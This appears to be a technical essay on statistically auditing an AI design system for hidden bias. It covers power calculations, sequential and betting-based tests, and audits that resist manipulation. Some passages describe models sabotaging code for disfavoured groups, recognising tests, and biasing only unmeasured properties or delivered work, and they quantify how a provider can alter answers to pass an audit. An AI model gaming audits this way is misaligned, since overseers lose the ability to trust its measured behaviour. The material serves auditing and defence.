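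The comparison also changes both the type of system and the place. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an account of earlier results from CrowdStrike's tests, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems in general had flaws. The rate for Tibet is only 4.4 points higher, with a p-value of about 0.26. The same account gives a rate of 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. But DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group, so the programs it wrote may come from a different mix of tasks.

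CrowdStrike probably has the data for a better test. The number 121 fits a plan with 12 general settings, each combined with 9 places or groups (counting "none" in both lists), plus 13 named organisations. This plan would give about 3,000 programs for Tibet and 3,000 with no place named, enough to detect a 4.4-point difference clearly.

The grading is another weak point. One person checked 85 of the grades, fewer than one for each version of the instructions, and the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. This sample can't show whether the grader's errors were equally common with and without political names. Such names could affect the grading, since *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies substantially lower when China or Russia supposedly endorsed them. The grader should never see the name, including in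 code comments.

### An attempt to repeat it

One attempt to repeat the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* (gersonkroiz) tested two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and a control phrase on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. Yes/no questions about specific flaws gave the same result, as did 282 samples from an existing security benchmark, which a conventional code scanner graded.

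This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's claim. With 100 programs per phrase, an audit would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. In one experiment, 85% of the programs counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The team also acknowledges that it had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details.

Results can also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on topics sensitive in China differently from other models, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, and anyone repeating its study should do the same.

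### Possible causes

CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected the code.

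Two later studies make this more plausible. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after the training stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and traced the models' preferences between countries to that stage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a later DeepSeek model, trained partly on insecure code, seemed normal in standard tests but misbehaved when its instructions mentioned coding. Neither study tested whether political words make code less secure.

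Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a report that gives deliberate sabotage and poor training examples from regions like Tibet as other possible explanations. A reader suggested that any odd detail might distract the model. Irrelevant text alone probably has little effect, since up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code changed security by at most 0.9 percentage points in *A.S.E 2.0* (2026). But a strange fact about the client could be more distracting. A fair control would be an equally unexpected phrase with no political meaning, such as "run by a Welsh choir".

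### The same brief for different users

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, varied the user's background in a similar test. They gave two models 1,055 programming problems, once with no information about the user and once for each of 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average when given the background. GPT-OSS-120B did 3.4% to 5.7% better. Differences in style and ease of maintenance were negligible, and security showed no consistent pattern.

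All 18 comparisons for a model share one set of baseline answers, with a single answer per problem. If Gemini's baseline answers happened to be unusually good, every background would appear to make its answers worse. The researchers also tried five ways of describing the user and kept the one that drew the most references to the user's background, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. For GPT-OSS-120B, 3,928 answers were unusable, and the baseline set was missing more than any other.

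For the brackets, an auditor could avoid these problems by running the unaltered brief several times as often as any altered one and comparing only briefs that the AI system completed in both forms. The altered briefs should include a few harmless changes, such as a different order number or an unfamiliar town. If those changes shift the share of aluminium by two percentage points, a shift of the same size for the partner's competitor is not evidence of bias.

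## How many designs an audit needs

An auditor should decide how many designs to collect before collecting any, because the number determines how small a bias the audit can detect. Suppose, for example, the engineers use bolts from the AI developer's partner in 30% of their brackets, and the AI system uses them in 33% of its own.

### Working out the number

The auditor first chooses the smallest tilt worth finding, the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the power. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart surgeons who plan clinical studies, points out that a statistician can't make the first choice, because it depends on what the difference would do in practice. Here the manufacturer might want to know if 300 in every 10,000 bolt orders go to a different supplier, which is a tilt of 3 percentage points. The usual values are 5% for the risk of a false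 alarm and 80% for the power.

With n independent brackets on each side and true shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

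n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 brackets on each side.

Halving the tilt to 1.5 points roughly quadruples the number of brackets needed, to about 14,900. If the tilt stays at 3 points, raising the power to 90% increases the number from 3,760 to about 5,030. A one-sided test for a lean towards the partner needs only about 2,960, but it would miss a lean in the other direction, like that of the Amazon model that avoided Amazon's services in VIBench. If 5% of the brackets are likely to fail the acceptance criteria, the auditor should order 3,760 / 0.95, or about 3,960.

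When the size of the portfolio is fixed, as it often is, the auditor has to calculate the *smallest detectable tilt* instead. This is the smallest tilt that an audit of a given size would find with a stated power. With 1,000 brackets on each side and 80% power, it is about 5.9 points. An audit of that size would find the three-point tilt only about 30% of the time.

### Several designs from one brief

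The formula assumes independent brackets, but five brackets that the AI system designs for the same brief will probably resemble one another. If m designs share a brief and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply the number of designs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five designs per brief and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The audit then needs about 8,270 brackets on each side, from about 1,650 briefs. Extra designs per brief soon add little, because five provide as much information as 2.3 independent designs, and a hundred provide only as much as 3.3.

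A tiny correlation within groups can reduce the effective sample size as much if the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a language model's judgements, collected 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within an item was only 0.066, but the observations carried only as much information as about 870 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test was about three times too small if the calculation ignored that many questions shared a passage. On another test, the standard error was only 10% too small, so the auditor can't use the same multiplier to correct every standard error.

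The 2.2 applies when the two sides work from different briefs. With matched briefs, a brief that favours the partner's bolts affects both sides, and much of its effect cancels out. Let r be the correlation between the two sides' underlying shares across briefs. Miller's formula for paired comparisons then gives a multiplier of

1 − ρ + mρ(1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the multiplier falls from 2.2 to 1.45, and the audit needs about 5,450 brackets on each side. At 0.8 it falls to 1, so five brackets for each of about 750 briefs are as good as 3,760 independent ones. (Miller's own example puts the saving from pairing at a third of the variance when r is 0.5 and the answers contain no randomness, but the formula gives a half.)

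The auditor can estimate ρ and r from a pilot with several designs per brief. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the AI system's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behaviour under study. At the lowest setting, a system that slightly prefers one make of bolt might choose it every time.

### Forty properties at once

If an auditor tests 40 unrelated properties at the 5% level and none has a tilt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the audit flags a property only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The stricter threshold changes 1.96 to 3.23 in the formula, which raises the number of brackets needed from 3,760 to about 7,900.

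Correcting for only the four properties in the bracket plan would require about 5,300 designs, so a short list saves a lot of work. *Holm's procedure* gives the same protection as Bonferroni but is slightly easier to pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 40, the next with 0.05 / 39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, and the number of designs it requires depends on how many tilts exist. If only one of the 40 properties has a tilt, it usually needs a p-value below about 0.00125 to be flagged, as with Bonferroni. If eight have tilts of three points each, the threshold is around 0.008, and about 5,800 brackets give each tilt an 80% chance of detection. In return, the auditor accepts that about one finding in 20 may be false. This is reasonable for a first pass that leads to a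 test on new designs, but Bonferroni or Holm is safer if a single finding could end a contract.

The table shows how the complications combine when the baseline share is 30%. It assumes 80% power, a Bonferroni correction for the 40 properties, and different briefs for the two sides wherever a brief produces five designs.

| Tilt | One property, one design per brief | One property, five per brief | 40 properties, one per brief | 40 properties, five per brief |
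|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,300 | 73,200 | 70,200 | 154,000 |
| 2 points | 8,390 | 18,500 | 17,700 | 38,900 |
| 3 points | 3,760 | 8,270 | 7,930 | 17,400 |
| 5 points | 1,370 | 3,020 | 2,900 | 6,370 |
| 10 points | 350 | 780 | 750 | 1,640 |

Free software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections, standard errors for grouped data and a power calculator.

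### Only five other designers

The calculation so far treats the engineers as one designer with a fixed share of 30%. But honest designers with the same briefs would have different habits. Suppose that their long-run shares have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even if everyone made a million brackets, the difference between one honest designer and the average of five others would have a standard error of

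√(4² + 4²/5) = 4.4 points.

Adding more brackets cannot reduce this. Adding designers helps only a little, because even with an unlimited number the standard error would still be 4 points. Honest habits could therefore easily produce a three-point tilt.

A spread of 4 points is easy to overlook because it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.008 between two brackets by the same designer. Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or teams to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial meant to raise breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. If mothers with the same team had a correlation of 0.07, the trial could not reach 80% power to detect that increase, however many mothers each team recruited. The smallest increase it could detect was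 12 points.

With five baseline designers, the auditor also has to estimate the spread from five numbers. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), on experiments in online marketplaces, notes that researchers with few groups usually replace the bell curve with the wider *t-distribution*, and that very unequal groups call for an even wider distribution. For five designers, the t-distribution raises the 1.96 to 2.78. The measured difference must then exceed about 12 points to be significant, and a true tilt must be about 16 points to have an 80% chance of detection.

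In more complicated cases, simulation is safer than a formula. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 groups, and the usual formulas would have greatly overstated its power, so it used simulation instead. The researchers added an effect of known size to simulated data, ran the planned test and recorded whether it detected the effect, repeating this 1,000 times for each effect size. An auditor can do the same using simulated designers with biases of known size.

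The limit also changes how to read VIBench. The share of single outputs that used Google's services had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across its three control models. If the controls represent models with no stake in the choice, the difference between one such model and the controls' average has a standard error of about 9.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lean of 18.8 points is twice that, which gives a p-value of about 0.18 with only three controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore clearly leans toward Google's services relative to these three models, but its lean may not be unusual among models in general.

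The spread matters if someone treats the difference as a sign that something is wrong with the AI system, but not if a manufacturer only wants to know how replacing its own five engineers will change its orders. Tests that compare the designer with itself avoid this problem.

### A large tilt in a few briefs

An average can hide a large tilt that affects only some briefs. Suppose the AI system favours the partner's bolts by 10 points in 5% of briefs, perhaps those for hospital pumps, and has no tilt in the rest. The tilt then averages 0.5 points over the whole portfolio, and an auditor needs about 132,000 brackets on each side to detect a rise from 30% to 30.5%.

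An auditor who knows which briefs to examine needs only about 350 of them on each side. The auditor could find that many in an ordinary portfolio of about 7,100 brackets, or write more briefs of that kind.

Even a rough idea of where to look reduces the number of designs an audit needs. Suppose the auditor sorts the briefs into 20 equally common types, only one of which is affected, and tests each type with a Bonferroni correction. This takes about 670 brackets per type, or 13,400 on each side, which is about a tenth of 132,000. It works only if the types are well chosen. If the affected briefs are spread evenly over all 20 types, splitting the portfolio makes the audit less sensitive.

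The auditor can also let early results guide later sampling. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI system that extracts details of patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. A sampling program that was not given the categories still learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the failures were could confirm them with as few as 15 to 25 observations. Those failures were much larger than a typical tilt, so these counts don't apply to brackets, although knowing where to look still helps.

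### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose that the audit of 3,760 brackets on each side finds the partner's bolts in 30.0% of the engineers' brackets and 30.4% of the AI system's. The difference is not significant, but that does not prove there is no tilt. The 95% interval is

0.4 ± 1.96 × 1.06, or −1.7 to +2.5 points.

The auditor should report that any tilt towards the partner is probably no more than 2.5 points, or 250 orders in 10,000. With 500 brackets on each side, the same percentages would give an interval of −5.3 to +6.1 points. Both audits would find "no significant difference", but only the larger one rules out a tilt of 5 points.

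It helps to decide in advance how small a tilt must be to be negligible. If the manufacturer can ignore anything below 3 points, the first audit supports calling the tilt negligible, because its whole interval lies between −3 and +3. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used such a band to study whether emotional stories sway the decisions of language models. With 20 answers per condition, the study could detect only differences of more than 40 points. With all 14,618 answers, the smallest detectable difference was about 2 points, and the observed effect was at most 0.3 points. The paper gives the detectable difference as both 2.2 and 1.6 points. The formula gives 2.2 if 14,618 is the total for both sides and 1.6 if it is the number on each side, so a report should always state which count it uses.

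An audit can also miss a difference that looks large. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), correct results rose by 27.6 points when the wording of feedback to a coding model changed. The smallest detectable effect for that model was 34.9 points, so the study could neither confirm an effect of that size nor rule it out. The paper reports such results as estimates with intervals. It also warns that comparing an effect with the smallest detectable one after the test only repeats the information in the p-value, so auditors should calculate power when planning the audit and report intervals with the results.

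The upper bound covers only the property that the auditor measured. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare a model's answers to two prompts by scoring how similar they are in meaning. They check for chance differences by shuffling the answers between the prompts, as Choi and colleagues did with product images. They stress that a negative result means only that this similarity score shows no detectable change. An upper bound on the average tilt also may not hold for small groups of briefs. In the hospital pump example, the average of 0.5 points would be well below a bound of 2.5.

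A weak audit is also easy to pass. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, fixed sampling plans often passed a model with a built-in failure. The statistics were correct, because the model had passed that audit, but a customer could easily take the pass as proof that the model was sound.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A manufacturer that keeps ordering brackets will want to repeat the audit as the portfolio grows. If the auditor runs an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% after one test to about 14% after five and 19% after ten, assuming equal batches. The risk grows because the measured difference fluctuates by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the threshold. As Zhou and colleagues note, an auditor who tests after every observation and continues indefinitely is certain to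 report a tilt eventually, even if none exists.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of brackets in advance and test once. But that could mean waiting months to learn about a change that happened in the first week.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, to detect changes in a process. Suppose the baseline share of brackets with the partner's bolts is known to be 30%, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 33%. After every 100 brackets, the auditor adds the number with the partner's bolts to a running total and subtracts 31.5, the midpoint between 30 and 33. If the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero.

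If five batches contain 33, 35, 29, 36 and 34 brackets with the partner's bolts, the running total after each batch is 1.5, 5.0, 2.5, 7.0 and 9.5. No single batch is remarkable, but their small excesses add up. The reset keeps the total from falling so far during a long quiet period that a later tilt would be hidden.

The auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit. With a limit of 20, by a standard approximation, the auditor gets a false alarm about once in 150 batches and detects a three-point tilt after about 12 batches, or 1,200 brackets, on average. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The auditor needs a second total that counts in the other direction to detect a tilt away from the partner.

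A CUSUM chart left running will eventually give a false alarm, so its users report the average time until that happens, the *average run length*. The chart suits an AI designer that may change with the next software update, but it relies on an accurate baseline. If the baseline is 30% but the engineers' true share is 31%, an AI system that also has a 31% share will set off the alarm much more often than planned.

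### A test that stays valid at every look

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that an auditor can check after every design without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that two designers are alike:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give both designers the same brief and score each design from 0 to 1, with b for the baseline and b′ for the audited designer.
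3. Let a small neural network, trained only on earlier designs, convert each score to a number φ between −0.5 and 0.5. It tries to make φ higher for the baseline than for the audited designer.
4. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, the size of difference that the auditor is willing to ignore.
5. Report a difference if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new designs and continue.

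If the two designers are alike, no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average, because the network must set each bet before it receives the next pair. Wealth that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues, so the auditor can stop at any time.

For the bolts, a simple bet could replace the network. The auditor raises the wealth by 7% when only the AI system uses the partner's bolts, lowers it by 7% when only the engineer does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With true shares of 33% and 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 2,900 pairs on average, and has an 80% chance of doing so within about 4,100. An ordinary one-sided test of fixed size needs 2,960 pairs, so an auditor who wants to be free to check the results at any time has to plan for roughly 40% more designs. A bet of 7% is best for a tilt of exactly three points,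 and a poorly chosen bet takes longer.

Richter and colleagues tested their method on three language models. They retrained each to give more toxic answers and saved ten versions along the way. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The test needed fewer prompts to detect more toxic versions.

In comparisons of each model with itself, the new test gave false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. An ordinary test repeated after every batch gave them in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models and in none for the third. But each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms, and the new test also had one. The mathematical guarantee is much better evidence for the method than this comparison.

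### What the tolerance means

No two designers are exactly alike, so a test with no tolerance will eventually report a difference between any two. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring a difference they considered harmless. For toxicity, they compared a model with itself under different randomness settings, which gave a tolerance of 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model they had trained on unrelated tasks. For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the difference between using a simple prompt and using one with examples. The test then distinguished the model from a better translator in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

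For a yes/no property such as the make of bolt, a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees at most a 5% risk of a false alarm when the tilt is no more than one point, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will find larger tilts. Dividing by e^0.01 reduces the wealth by about 1% with every pair, and if the tilt is five points, even the best bet gains only about 0.3% per pair. The wealth therefore shrinks, and the test will probably never report the tilt. The gains exceed this loss only when the tilt is more than about 9.5 points.

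*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) puts the tolerance in a better place. Its test multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(Z − δ),

where Z is an estimate of the difference from the latest observation, λ is the size of the bet and δ is the difference to ignore. If the true difference is no larger than δ, the wealth still can't grow on average. But with a small enough bet, it grows whenever the difference is larger. For the bolts, with a tolerance of one point and a true tilt of three, the wealth reaches 20 after about 6,500 pairs on average.

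The method also reduces the number of time-consuming measurements an audit needs. It predicts the result for every item and uses a sample of real measurements to correct the predictions. For example, an auditor could estimate each bracket's strength with a quick formula and run the full simulation on only some of the brackets.

### Deciding what to watch along the way

A CUSUM chart and a fixed bet both need a property chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can change what it measures as data arrive. At each step, the program uses past data to estimate what has changed, then bets on the next observation. In one version, a language model generates yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

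The method starts a new bet with every observation so that it can detect a change that begins at any time. It either adds up the wealth of all the bets or, like CUSUM, takes the largest. In the ideal case, an alarm limit of 10,000 guarantees that false alarms come after at least 10,000 observations on average. The auditor can't reuse the limit of 20 from Richter and colleagues' test, because it would guarantee an average of only 20 observations.

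The researchers tried it on notes that an AI system drafted for doctors in a rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known update. The programs that adapted found the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. The suggested questions also showed that doctors less often had to reorganise the notes or remove unnecessary text after the update, which matched what many of them reported.

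To detect a small tilt, the method would need a much larger baseline than the 30 examples the researchers used to approximate normal behaviour. Thirty examples were enough for changes such as a rise from 52% to 88% in the share of reviews that mentioned the atmosphere. But with 30 brackets, a share of 30% has a standard error of 8.4 points, so the baseline alone could be wrong by several times the three-point tilt.

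## When the designer knows what is measured

The calculations so far assume that the AI system would design the same brackets whether or not anyone measured them. An *adaptive designer* changes its output in response to what it knows or infers about the audit. Adapting doesn't require deceit. If a developer retrains its AI system after each audit until the reported tilts disappear, the retraining may move the lean to properties that nobody measured.

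### How much room the known metrics leave

Suppose the developer's partner sells several of the parts in a bracket, and the AI system favors brackets with a higher total cost for those parts. Among the acceptable designs for a typical brief, this cost has a standard deviation of $2. With no audit, the AI system raises the average cost of those parts by 0.2 standard deviations, or 40 cents per bracket.

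Now the auditor announces a list of metrics, such as material and plate thickness, and the AI system keeps its average for each one equal to the engineers' average. It can still choose among acceptable designs, but only in ways that don't change those averages.

How tightly this binds the designer depends on R², the share of the variation in spending that the known metrics predict. In the *linear-Gaussian* case, all the quantities follow bell curves and all the relationships are straight lines. Spending then splits into two independent parts:

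spending = part predicted by the known metrics + leftover.

If σ is the standard deviation of spending, the leftover has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − R²). The average of the predicted part cannot move while the metrics stay level, so the designer can shift only the leftover. If it departs from the ordinary mix of designs as strongly as before, the lean it can still achieve is

lean = c × σ × √(1 − R²),

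where c is the strength of that departure, here 0.2. With R² = 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the lean halves from 40 cents to 20.

A smaller lean is also harder to detect. Even an auditor who suspects the partner and measures the spending directly needs 2 × 7.85 / d² independent brackets on each side for 80% power, where d is the lean in standard deviations. Halving d from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the number needed, from about 390 to 1,570.

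| R² | Lean still possible | Brackets needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 cents | 390 |
| 0.5 | 28 cents | 780 |
| 0.75 | 20 cents | 1,570 |
| 0.9 | 13 cents | 3,920 |
| 0.99 | 4 cents | 39,200 |

Metrics are therefore worth having even when the designer knows what they are, because they still shrink the lean. But they must predict the favoured property very well to shrink it much. A single metric that correlates at 0.5 with spending gives an R² of 0.25, which reduces the lean by only 13%.

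The auditor can recover the lost power by subtracting the predicted part from each bracket's spending and comparing the leftovers. With R² = 0.75, the leftovers have a standard deviation of $1, so a lean of 20 cents is again 0.2 standard deviations and 390 brackets on each side are enough. The adjustment doesn't hide the bias here because the averages of the known metrics are the same on both sides, but adjusting for features that the designer chose can hide a bias in other situations.

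### When the usual relationships break down

The factor √(1 − R²) does not depend on bell curves. For any mix of designs, an auditor can measure how far the designer has moved from the baseline mix with the *χ² divergence*, the average over the designer's output of

(designer's share of this kind of design / baseline's share) − 1.

If a designer keeps the averages of the known metrics unchanged, it can shift the average of another property by at most σ√((1 − R²)χ²). Here σ is the standard deviation of that property across unbiased designs, R² is the share of its variance explained by a linear regression on the known metrics, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the designer's choices from unbiased ones. For a designer that chooses aluminium 53% of the time instead of 50%, χ² is 0.53 × 0.06 − 0.47 × 0.06 = 0.0036.

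In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proved a bound with the same kind of term for AI systems that train on a stand-in for the real goal. They also used a traffic simulation to show what happens when a system moves too far from ordinary behaviour. The real goal was short journeys and the stand-in was average speed, and the two go together when people drive normally. Cars trained only to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The score on the real goal fell from −2,280 for ordinary driving to −57,380. When the researchers penalised χ² divergence from ordinary driving, the score rose to −1,150.

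An R² calculated from the engineers' brackets is therefore weak evidence about brackets unlike any the engineers draw. If the AI system uses a kind of design that never occurs in the baseline, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. The auditor should look for such designs and examine them separately.

### Test briefs and delivered work

Besides keeping a few averages level, a designer that recognises a test can produce one kind of design for the auditor and another for customers.

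Current models are good at recognising tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave records of its own work to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

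A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the results are harder to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model commented too often on being tested. Disguising tests better may not always help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks are recognisable as tests because nobody would yet give them to an AI system for real. A neutral brief with two identical bolts at identical prices has a similar weakness.

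Auditing delivered work avoids this problem because the auditor measures the same brackets that customers bolt to their walls. If the designer biases its designs only when it believes nobody is checking, the bias will be in those brackets.

This works only if the designer and its developer have no influence over which designs the auditor sees. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators searched for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. An auditor of brackets should take the files from the manufacturer's records, not from the AI developer, and choose which ones to measure only after delivery.

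Delivered work has disadvantages too. It comes without matched baseline designs, so the auditor has to have engineers design a random sample of the same orders. A manufacturer also can't use it to check a new version of the AI system before putting that version into use.

When the designer knows what is measured, real past orders make better test briefs than invented ones. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 judged real and simulated conversations to be tests at similar rates. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after a release. On the subset where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against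 54% for those prompts.

The method also made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. An auditor who reissues old bracket orders should therefore use the same parts catalogue, software and instructions as in production.

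Once the new version is in service, the auditor can compare the brackets that version designs for the reissued test orders with those it delivers for similar orders. If the partner's bolts appear in 30% of the test brackets and 33% of the delivered ones, the designer may be treating test orders differently. Confirming a gap that small takes about 3,760 independent brackets of each kind.

### Hiding the sample

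An auditor who can only run a test can still make that test harder to pass selectively. Godinot and colleagues studied AI systems that make yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares the share of positive decisions in two groups of people, and the company fails if the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. A dishonest company can change some of its answers to pass.

Each changed answer moves one group's share by one divided by the size of that group. The company must therefore change at least

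m = (true gap − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the audit has 400 questions, half for each group, and the company has to hide a disparity of 0.01, then m = 0.01 × 200 = 2. Two changed answers among 400 are enough.

To catch this, the auditor can plant k questions whose honest answers are already known, for example because an ordinary customer asked them earlier. Let q be the chance that the company fails to recognise a planted question. With m changed answers among n, the probability of catching at least one is

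P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ.

With q = 0.8 and five planted questions, P = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵, or about 2%. With fifty planted questions, P rises only to 18%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions in a larger set:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of questions, say 2,000.
2. The company answers all of them and hands over a *digest*, a short code computed from the answers that would no longer match if it changed any of them.
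3. The auditor looks up 400 answers, chosen at random, with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor reads.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400.

The company now has to spread its changes over all 2,000 answers. It also needs a safety margin, because it doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to change

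m = (true gap − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the full set. For a 95% chance of passing, this gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. The detection formula, with 2,000 in place of 400, then gives 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 220/2,000)⁵, or about 37%.

That figure overstates how well the method works, because 220 changes are sufficient but not necessary. If about half of all decisions are positive and the tolerance is wide enough, a bell-curve estimate gives a number closer to 84, which lowers the detection probability to 16%. A company willing to fail half the time needs only 10 changes, the same 0.5% of the answers as before, and the auditor again has a 2% chance of catching it.

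In the paper's experiments, hiding the questions roughly doubled the probability of detection in seven comparisons on three datasets. For gender in a set of credit card records, for example, it rose from 20.2% to 36.4% with 50 planted questions. But this increase reflects different assumptions about the company in the two audits. For the open audit, the calculation assumes that the company removes half its gap. In the hidden one, the safety margin exceeds the tolerance in all seven cases, so the company cannot reliably pass, and the calculation assumes that it removes the whole gap. That requires changing twice the share of answers, which accounts for the doubling.

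### From yes/no decisions to brackets

The cryptography lets a company keep most of its answers private, but a manufacturer rarely needs it because it already has every delivered file. It can treat the whole portfolio as the large set and draw 400 brackets at random for an expensive simulation. A designer that can't predict the draw has to remove the bias from nearly all its brackets to be confident of passing.

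Planted questions are less useful for auditing designs. A loan model normally gives the same answer to the same question, but an AI system given the same order for a bracket may choose aluminium one day and steel the next. A single bracket that differs from an earlier one is therefore not evidence of bias.

An auditor needs to sample briefs at random rather than rely on choosing them cleverly. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a company that can change its model after the audit as long as it keeps the answers it has already given. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions limits later changes better than random sampling. The proof covers yes/no decisions, but modern design models are at least as flexible as the proof requires. An auditor therefore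 can't be certain about brackets designed after a passed audit, and has to keep sampling.

### Scoring equivalent designs by the worst of them

A metric can also miss a bias because it treats equivalent designs differently. If the catalogue lists the partner's bolt under several part numbers, some with the partner's name and others with a distributor's, a metric that searches for the partner's name counts only some of the orders that earn the partner money.

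*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this problem for platforms that recommend posts and videos. An automatic detector gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1, and a regulator requires the average score of the items a platform shows to stay below a limit. A platform can meet the limit by showing the same harmful content with a new caption or thumbnail that lowers its score.

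Their remedy is to group equivalent versions into classes before the audit and give every version the highest score in its class:

new score of v = max {score of u : u is in the same class as v}.

Switching versions then no longer changes the score. Among all scoring rules that treat a class uniformly and never lower an existing score, this one raises scores the least.

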